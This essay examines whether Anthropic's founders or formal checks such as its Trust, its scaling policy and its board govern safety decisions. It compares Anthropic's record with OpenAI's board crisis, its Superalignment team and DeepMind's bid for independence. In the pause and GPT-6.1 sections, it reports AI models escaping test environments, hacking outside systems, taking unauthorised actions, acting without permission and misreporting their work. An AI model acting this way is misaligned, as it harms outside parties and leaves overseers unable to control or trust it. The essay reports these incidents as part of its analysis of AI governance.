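The next revisions, from April to July 2026, didn't all favour the executives. On 29 April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews, a veto over the choice of reviewers and a right to regular briefings. This is the only revision that clearly took effect while the Trust's appointees had a majority on the board. That may be a coincidence, but one would expect it if the majority influenced the revisions.

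That majority no longer exists. If the chief executive can still break ties, then while the seventh seat is empty, Dario Amodei could propose a change to the RSP and cast the deciding vote for it, even if all three of the Trust's directors objected.

### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic rewrote its most important threshold twice in the five months after February. The threshold is supposed to mark when AI is dramatically speeding up AI development. One way to cross it is to double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. If a normal year makes AI development 9 times more effective, through more computing power and better methods, a year at double the rate would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective.

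In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the progress of AI itself, not the productivity of researchers. Researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily make twice the progress, so this reading made the threshold harder to cross. In July, the company added that a constant or slowing rate of progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold should detect accelerating self-improvement, and that AI might just be making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

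Both changes can be defended, but both made the threshold harder to reach. The July change took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report. In that report's public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The company's central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

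Nobody can measure the speed of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the answer depended on Anthropic's judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review, though METR was allowed to disclose that it had done so.

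Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had concluded in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both can be true, since expected acceleration counts under the RSP as well as observed acceleration.

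The announcement is evidence against the most cynical view, that Anthropic would have kept moving the threshold to avoid ever crossing it. But it wasn't clearly a sacrifice, because it came nine days before the shares began trading, and investors may well have been pleased to hear that AI was about to double the company's rate of progress.

Meeting the threshold also doesn't force Anthropic to slow down. It would have to delay only if it was clearly ahead or if its relevant rivals all had strong safeguards, and it judges both conditions itself. Even the compulsory outside review may not apply yet, because it depends on a model being highly capable, and Anthropic has concluded that Mythos 5.2 isn't. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a short delay in training the next model, but Amodei could probably have decided against it without breaking any of the company's rules.

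## What the founders did when safety was costly

In the essay announcing that delay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought the record was more mixed. He thought the company sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

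A sacrifice is good evidence of the founders' conviction if they knew roughly what they were giving up and a company that only wanted to look careful would have acted differently. Some of their best-known sacrifices meet these conditions better than others.

### An early Claude, 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It said a year later that it had decided to use the model for safety research instead of offering it to the public. Time reported that Dario Amodei made the decision and worried about setting off a race to build more powerful systems.

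The founders held Claude back when no formal check required them to, since the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the Responsible Scaling Policy were not created until 2023. This turned out to be a huge commercial sacrifice. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and, by one widely quoted estimate, had about 100 million users within two months. When Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, it had to compete with a product that was already widely known.

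When Anthropic was young and had hardly any revenue, it chose not to release something that might have made it famous. The founders' supporters can reasonably call this their best example.

But Amodei couldn't have known how much the model was worth. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and its popularity surprised even the people who built it. The founders gave up an opportunity that looked modest but turned out to be huge, so their decision is weaker evidence of what they would do when they know how much they stand to lose.

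Anthropic also said that it began to release Claude because the gap between its model and the best public systems had narrowed. That makes sense if it had held Claude back to avoid speeding up a race, since holding back could do little once ChatGPT was out. But the restraint lasted only until a competitor moved, so the episode doesn't show whether the founders would hold back while their rivals went ahead.

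### Gulf money, 2025

In July 2025 Wired published a message from Amodei telling staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He had long argued that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI, and CNBC had reported in 2024 that Anthropic was refusing Saudi money for national security reasons. In the message, he wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more of capital, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He called "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle to run a business on.

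Amodei accepted that the investments would probably enrich dictators, and that the investors could gain some soft influence because they might put in more money later. He wanted them to have no role in governing the company. He said he would have preferred that no AI company take such money, but that others had already gone further by planning large data centres in the region.

The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX helped lead its $30 billion round in February 2026.

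The Trust had chosen only two of the company's directors by July 2025, so it could object but couldn't outvote the rest of the board. If the trustees objected, they did so privately. Amodei told staff that he disliked the decision but had made it anyway.

A critic can see this as an unusually clear case of drift. When one of Anthropic's principles became expensive, its chief executive explained why one company couldn't afford to keep it alone. Anthropic used the same reasoning seven months later when it dropped its promise to pause. A defender can answer that an insincere leader would have given a more flattering explanation, and that Amodei predicted in the message that people would accuse him of hypocrisy.

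The decision itself is weak evidence for either reading, because sincere and insincere leaders would both have taken the money. Someone who believes that careful people must stay at the front of AI development will accept funds from almost anyone who doesn't ask for control. The memo is more useful as evidence of how much people with this belief are willing to accept.

### The Pentagon's deadline, 2026

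By early 2026 Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the language, according to the dates in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on the second day.

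The contract was worth up to $200 million, a little over 1% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. The retaliation went much further than the contract, and President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The exclusion also covered contractors who used Claude in their work for the department.

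*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors the dispute could cause it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. The company also warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Anthropic sued, and two courts reached opposite conclusions. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company and ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI.

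The majority also counted some of Anthropic's safety measures against it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the judges noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an ongoing military operation overseas. The department was therefore unsure that the model would work when needed, and the judges considered this reason enough to exclude it.

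On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not yet decided, so the panel's ruling stood.

Amodei met Hegseth, and under Amodei's leadership the company refused to drop a restriction. Nobody inside Anthropic had a written power to make him refuse, and the Trust has none over strategy. Only the government used a formal power over the decision, and it did so to punish the company for keeping the restriction. In the clearest case so far of an outsider overruling Anthropic, the outsider wanted fewer limits, although supporters of formal checks usually imagine that the person with the veto will be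 more careful than the founders.

This is also the best evidence of conviction in the founders' record. They knew the deadline and could see that the other side was powerful and angry. Accepting the government's wording would have been easy to explain to investors. A rival could also take the work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within days.

Anthropic also gained from the refusal. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts in the following days, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges, a group of retired senior officers and some Catholic moral theologians. A company that competes for researchers may well value such a reputation at more than $200 million. But it is hard to believe that anyone planned the dispute for this purpose, since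 nobody could have known in February how it would end.

But the refusal isn't much of a test of what worries most of Anthropic's critics, because a company could refuse every military contract it was offered and still develop dangerous systems as fast as it could. Amodei turned down two uses of an existing model, which didn't require him to delay a training run or let a competitor build something more powerful first. In the same week, Anthropic published the version of the RSP without its earlier promise to pause.

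### Mythos, withheld and then released

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, partly because the model was extremely good at getting past cybersecurity defences. It gave selected organisations access so they could find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone.

By waiting, Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best model. Nobody outside the company can reliably estimate the lost revenue. A very large model is expensive to run, so if computing power was short, Anthropic gave up less than it seems. Investors weren't put off, and the company's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion by June.

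Under the RSP, the decision belonged to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Trustees reportedly encouraged them to limit the release. If so, this is one of the few known cases in which the Trust was involved in a decision about a particular model, though through influence rather than a formal check. The trustees could not block the release directly, and their right to regular briefings took effect only on 29 April. Outsiders also don't know whether the executives had already decided. A chief executive can easily take advice he already agrees with, so the episode would be more informative if Amodei had wanted a general release and the trustees had talked him out of it.

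Supporters can say that Anthropic acted as a careful company should. It found a dangerous capability, gave defenders a head start, built safeguards and then released the model. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". One of those guardrails then drew a backlash from AI researchers, who found it buried in a 319-page safety document.

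Sceptics argue that calling a model too dangerous to sell is excellent advertising for the company that made it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". A few days after filing confidentially for its stock-market listing, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its peers agreed and someone could enforce the slowdown. The Next Web put the withheld model, the call for a slowdown, the release and the listing into one timeline and called the result a paradox.

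The marketing explanation became less convincing over the summer, because the danger turned out to be real. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies escaped their testing environments, and that some of them hacked into outside systems while pursuing a task. So Anthropic was probably telling the truth about Mythos in April. But a true warning can also help sell a product, and Anthropic benefited commercially from this one after only two months.

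### The summer pause

In mid-August 2026, Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was pausing some of its work because its next model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as openly diverging.

Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that nobody had authorised, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The dates leave it unclear whether Anthropic had already paused this training when it was saying that it didn't need to slow down.

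Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. This is better than reassigning them for a fixed number of weeks, because the work continues until the problem is fixed, although Anthropic wrote the criteria and presumably judged whether the teams had met them.

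The pause was a real interruption in the months before a huge share sale. Revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which was slow for Anthropic. But Mowshowitz, reading the prospectus, attributed the slowdown mainly to unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI, so the pause itself may have cost little.

Anthropic also seems to have had little choice, since a company about to sell shares can't easily keep training models after one of them has misbehaved in public. OpenAI stopped some of its work too. If both companies responded to similar trouble in the same way, the response is poor evidence that Anthropic's leaders are unusually committed.

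### Six weeks in November

In September, Amodei (2026) went further than he had before, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The media scholar David Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

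The jibe is fair but incomplete. The sale raised $81 billion, so Anthropic can better afford to wait, but it also brought in many new owners who would prefer that the company not wait.

The October prospectus seemed to settle what Amodei's proposal meant in practice. Mowshowitz read it to mean that Anthropic would let in embedded evaluators on its own, but would pace frontier development and adopt the other measures only if they applied to the whole industry.

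Five weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic was taking alone:

| Step | Length | Estimated effect on AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in pretraining the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| Wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days, as an experiment | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, if the wait continues throughout |
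| Pause in general releases of new frontier models | Until the filters against misuse improve | No estimate |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. The estimates are medians from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as given in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

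Amodei said no incident had prompted the pretraining delay. The company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (essay quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It would use the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment, roughly how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He was prepared to extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

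None of this needed anyone else's approval, and no formal check required it. The same people could therefore shorten the delay, drop the 14-day wait or decide in January that the safeguards were good enough.

#### What the delay cost Anthropic

Amodei argued that six weeks was very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's estimate seems to contradict him, since it implies that the delay added about one day of safety for every two and a half weeks. Lifland's explanation is that Anthropic delayed one pretraining run but didn't stop research, so its staff can go on improving methods and working with existing models. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

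Both men could be right, because they are measuring different things. A product launch may slip by the full six weeks while the date at which AI becomes dangerous hardly moves, in which case Anthropic would lose sales for very little extra safety. Accepting the delay would still be evidence of the founders' conviction, because that depends on what they thought they were giving up.

The pause may also have done Anthropic little commercial harm. In a discussion of the announcement, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be such an egregious deception that someone inside would expose it. That is probably true of an outright lie, but exposure is less likely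 if Anthropic scheduled a real pause for when pretraining had just finished, because nobody would have needed to lie.

According to the same discussion, OpenAI had slowed down by about as much because of its own safety problems that autumn, so Anthropic may have lost little ground to its closest rival by waiting. Anthropic had also released Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November and wasn't short of new models to sell.

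Investors didn't seem to mind the pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, a gain of over $100 billion for a company worth more than $1.5 trillion. Even calculated from the offer price, that rise would have added about $1.4 billion to the value of each founder's 240 million shares.

The rise may have had other causes. There were rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which might well excite shareholders. Investors may also have already known about a delay. On the day trading began, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that the prospectus disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month to protect a new model's weights.

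If this was the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, it rebuts the cynical theory that he kept the bad news back until he had the investors' money. In that case, the announcement was also less of a sacrifice, because Anthropic had already told the market.

The staff changes look like a bigger sacrifice than the dates. Over the preceding months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that build and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. That is only about 2% of the workforce, but these are the people who are hardest for an AI company to replace. The earlier group moved indefinitely, whereas the product engineers in the summer could return once they had met their criteria. Because outsiders can't easily check such a change, it is less useful for publicity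 and therefore, if it lasts, better evidence of conviction.

#### Did Anthropic slow down alone after all?

The November steps don't really overturn Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. Anthropic did more on its own than he had expected from the filing, but it kept each step small. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and thinks even that is too short.

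ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic was also developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, which it didn't, it would still have made 77% more progress that year than the year before, since 46 weeks at the new speed equal 92 at the old one.

Amodei wrote that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because its benefits are so large. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that stopping alone is a bad bet if there is an 80% chance that things go well when Anthropic moves quickly and only a 60% chance when somebody else does.

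The argument is valid, but it depends entirely on the 20-point difference, which the founders are the most likely to overestimate. If the true figures were 70% and 68%, Anthropic would be adding to the pressure on everyone else for almost no gain. Lifland's group rejects the choice itself. It would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to seek an agreement with China, and return to racing, as slowly as it could, only if China refused.

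Amodei added in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". He may well mean it, but the promise takes effect only if he changes his mind, so it offers no protection if he is honestly mistaken about whether AI can be built safely.

### How much one costly act should count

Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that the founders are truly committed to safety, and an even chance that they are strategic, in the sense that they act carefully only when it helps the company. The founders then do something costly. The outsider should update with a simple rule:

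odds of conviction afterwards = odds before × (chance that committed leaders would do it ÷ chance that strategic leaders would do it)

All the percentages in the table are invented. Each row starts from an even chance.

| Costly act | Committed leaders would do it | Strategic leaders would do it | Belief in conviction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A six-week delay that investors welcome | 80% | 50% | 62% |
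| Refusing the Pentagon under threat | 70% | 20% | 78% |
| Holding back for a year while rivals release models and the shares fall | 30% | 2% | 94% |

For the delay, the odds go from 1 to 1.6, which is a probability of 62%.

Several costly acts are stronger evidence than one, but usually by less than people suppose. If the refusal and the delay were independent, the outsider could multiply the two ratios, 3.5 and 1.6, and would end up 85% sure. But strategic leaders who had refused the Pentagon and seen Claude rise in the download charts would have learned that caution is good for business. If this raises their chance of announcing a delay from 50% to 75%, the delay moves the outsider only from 78% to 79%.

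The year-long pause would be far more convincing evidence of the founders' commitment, but they have never done anything like it. This should lower belief in their commitment only slightly, because under the same invented numbers, committed leaders would decline such a pause 70% of the time. If the probability that they are committed starts at 50%, it falls to 42% after they decline.

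## What happened at OpenAI and DeepMind

Nobody has yet tried to overrule Anthropic's founders, but OpenAI's history gives some idea of what might happen if somebody did. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their full legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days they had agreed to take him back.

### How OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and lost

At the time, a nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI. The members were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the three outsiders formed a majority.

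| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 November | The four directors dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also remove Brockman as chair, and he resigns from the company. |
| 18–19 November | Microsoft and other investors press for Altman's return. Talks fail, and the board appoints Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. |
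| 20 November | Microsoft offers jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who follows them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threaten to go. Sutskever signs their letter. |
| 21 November | The board agrees to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lose their board seats, and D'Angelo stays. |

The directors never lost a vote or a court case. After Sutskever changed sides, the three outsiders were still a majority of the four remaining directors and could legally have kept Altman out, but they would have been running a company with hardly any staff. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology, so the people who left could have continued much the same work at Microsoft, under Altman and without the nonprofit board.

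Staff loyalty settled the matter, though money also played a large part. Time noted that OpenAI's employees held valuable equity and would soon have been able to sell some of it in a planned share sale. Outsiders can't tell how many signed the letter to support Altman, how many to protect the share sale, and how many because their colleagues had.

That weekend the directors also asked Dario Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, and he declined. They had the legal power to appoint a leader, and evidently they also wanted one who cared about safety. But if he had accepted, most of the staff would have been leaving when he arrived.

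Stokel-Walker reports that a law firm reviewed the crisis for OpenAI's new board and found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted Altman's dismissal. Toner later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. If she is right, the two explanations are hard to separate, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them about it.

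The episode is therefore good evidence about whether directors can remove a popular chief executive, but not about whether they can stop a dangerous model. The directors gave their staff almost no explanation. If they had been able to show employees an alarming test result, some of the 700 might not have signed.

The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried thinks the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. He told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that they thought Altman couldn't be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI, but Altman is still there and the directors who cared about safety have gone. So a failed attempt to use a formal check can be worse than no attempt, because it removes the people who were willing to use the check.

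#### Could it happen at Anthropic?

That weekend, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same thing could happen there, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. One of his reasons was that directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust also owe duties to shareholders, so they probably couldn't do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board had done. Amodei told Time that Anthropic's "checks and balances" made such an event much harder.

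This reassured investors, but it should worry anyone who counts on the Trust to restrain the founders. Israel also seems to have overstated it, since ordinary boards owe duties to shareholders and still dismiss chief executives. The duties matter more after a dismissal, because a director would find it hard to defend one that had driven out the staff and wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars.

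Fried thinks the investors' power to end the Trust by a large enough majority also restrains the trustees. He expects trustees to back off when investors strongly dislike their plans, and he considers this a strength of the design. The founders' shares can probably block a vote to end the Trust currently. But if the trustees had just removed Amodei, the founders would vote with the investors, and the trustees would lose their best protection.

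Anthropic's staff might behave differently from OpenAI's, because enough of them worry about AI that trustees with good evidence of danger could perhaps persuade some of them. But Anthropic's staff own stock too, and they may admire Amodei as much as OpenAI's staff admired Altman. Trustees who planned to act would need to persuade four directors and, almost as urgently, a few hundred senior researchers.

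### The computing power that Superalignment never got

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised that over the next four years the team would get 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

OpenAI's promise was less generous than it sounded because it was for a fifth of the computing power the company had in July 2023, which would become a smaller share as the total grew. If the total tripled every year, a hypothetical but not absurd rate, the promised amount would be about 7% of it after one year and about 2% after two.

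Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never come close to giving its Superalignment team the promised 20% of computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever announced that month that he was leaving, and Leike resigned hours later, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that the company had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it.

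OpenAI then disbanded the team. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* recounts that Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for very powerful AI, left later that year after six years there, and that OpenAI dissolved his team too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff working on long-term safety had left.

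The leaders who allocated the chips decided the outcome in this case. They preferred to use the chips for something else, and nobody had written authority to make them keep the promise. This supports the argument by the founders' defenders that budgets are important.

Sutskever cared about safety, and he was a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and, until the crisis, a board member. His team still didn't get its chips. Chris Olah is in a somewhat similar position at Anthropic, though his odds are better because his six co-founders probably agree with him about AI risk more than Sutskever's colleagues did. If they stopped agreeing, his vote among the founders wouldn't help, because it doesn't cover budgets.

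When Leike resigned from OpenAI, a rival was willing to hire him, and he joined Anthropic before the end of the month. Anthropic has gained from moves like his, which may be partly why its staff care so much about safety. If Anthropic became less committed to safety, its worried researchers would have fewer obvious places to go, so their threats to leave might be less convincing than they were at OpenAI.

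### A committee that can halt a release

On paper, OpenAI now has a stronger check on releases than Anthropic. In September 2024 it announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee with the authority to delay a launch over safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the four-member committee (Peters, *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*).

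At that stage the company had given the committee its power and could presumably have taken it back. This changed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, could have opposed the plan in court. To avoid this, OpenAI signed an agreement that lets the committee, which belongs to the foundation, require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the release meets all the company's own safety thresholds.

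Anthropic's trustees have no such power, apart from their narrow veto over some risk reports. The foundation can also appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's business, not just a majority. And OpenAI made its promise to a public official, whereas Anthropic can rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy by itself.

The committee's power is also moderate enough to use. In 2023 the directors could only remove Altman or put up with him. If the committee holds back a model for two months, the staff miss a launch date but keep their leader, so a revolt is much less likely. Anthropic's trustees, like the 2023 directors, still have mainly a drastic option.

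The committee has more power than independence. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so vetoing a release could mean overruling a plan they had already approved there. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has kept Kolter off the business's board for this reason. Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, sits on the foundation's board and is only an observer on the business's board.

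Gioino reports that Altman selected the current board. If directors feel loyal to him, or remember what happened to Toner and McCauley, they may be slow to use even a clear legal right. Fried also thinks OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. Officials might refuse, but the board's legal power is not guaranteed to last.

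The committee also acts after management has decided. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules on dangerous models, an internal group assesses the risks, and then the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee has to notice a bad decision and step in. Anthropic's board is in roughly the same position, except that OpenAI's committee could stop the release by itself.

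### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal passage in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. It did badly on alignment tests. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) adds that the model was more deceptive than earlier versions and failed to tell people what it had and hadn't done.

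Jain described the decision as finding the right line. A model that keeps asking for permission is safer, but it may give up too easily when a task gets hard. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*), which suggests a fairly close judgement rather than an obvious emergency.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't make clear who made the decision. Under the company's framework, that was up to Altman or someone he had designated. It was quite possibly a delegate, since eWeek's *OpenAI Cleaned House and Threw Out Sora, Disney, and More* had reported in the spring that Altman was handing off oversight of safety and security to concentrate on raising money and building data centres. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes OpenAI's decision as "seemingly unilateral" and doesn't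 mention the Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have pressed for it privately, but on the public evidence, the executives shelved the model and nobody used a formal check.

So the leaders' will decided this case too, this time in favour of caution. Many people would say Altman has less conviction about safety than Anthropic's founders. If his company can hold back a finished model, a safety-minded founder may be less essential than Anthropic's supporters think. But the case doesn't support the argument for formal checks either.

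OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had got into an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, and had leaked users' images. During the summer, an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded in August by pausing about two weeks of training and putting its largest run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of its most capable training runs. That figure isn't directly comparable to the fifth of its computing power that OpenAI had failed to give Superalignment, but the incidents had clearly changed what the company would spend on safety.

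OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. This was an honest error that neither the leaders' intentions nor the committee's veto prevented. The veto covered releases, so it would not have applied to a model still in testing.

Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe AI, which makes it unlikely that the decision was a publicity stunt. However, OpenAI kept the underlying base model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost only weeks.

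The case also weakens some of the evidence for the Anthropic founders' conviction. In the earlier invented example, a six-week delay raised belief in their commitment from 50% to 62%. That assumed a 50% chance that strategic leaders would delay. If trouble with its models makes even a mainly commercial company likely to delay, that chance should perhaps be 70%, and the delay then raises belief only to 53%. Alternatively, Altman may be more committed than his critics suppose. Outsiders can't rule that out, for the same reason they can't be sure about Amodei.

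Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but should never have been the one to make it, since a competitor might use the delay to get ahead. Toner and McCauley came to a similar conclusion after losing their seats. They wrote in 2024 that self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of immense profits, even with the best intentions, and that governments had to play an active part.

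### DeepMind's founders ask Google for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, and they worried about it from early on. Legg said in a 2011 interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered disease. This worry made them more like Anthropic's founders than most technology entrepreneurs were.

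In 2014 DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google for a reported £400 million. The sale gave them money and computing power. At their request, Google also agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics board. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in the magazine 1843 that a confidential agreement gave this board ultimate control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built.

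That would have been a remarkable formal check, but the board seems to have met only once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk was a member, and a few months later he helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google.

The founders then tried to get legal independence for the whole company. Parmy Olson gave the fullest early account of this effort in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021. The founders negotiated with Google for years. Their proposals included a structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI. In 2017 they told their staff at a retreat in Scotland that DeepMind planned to separate from Google. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

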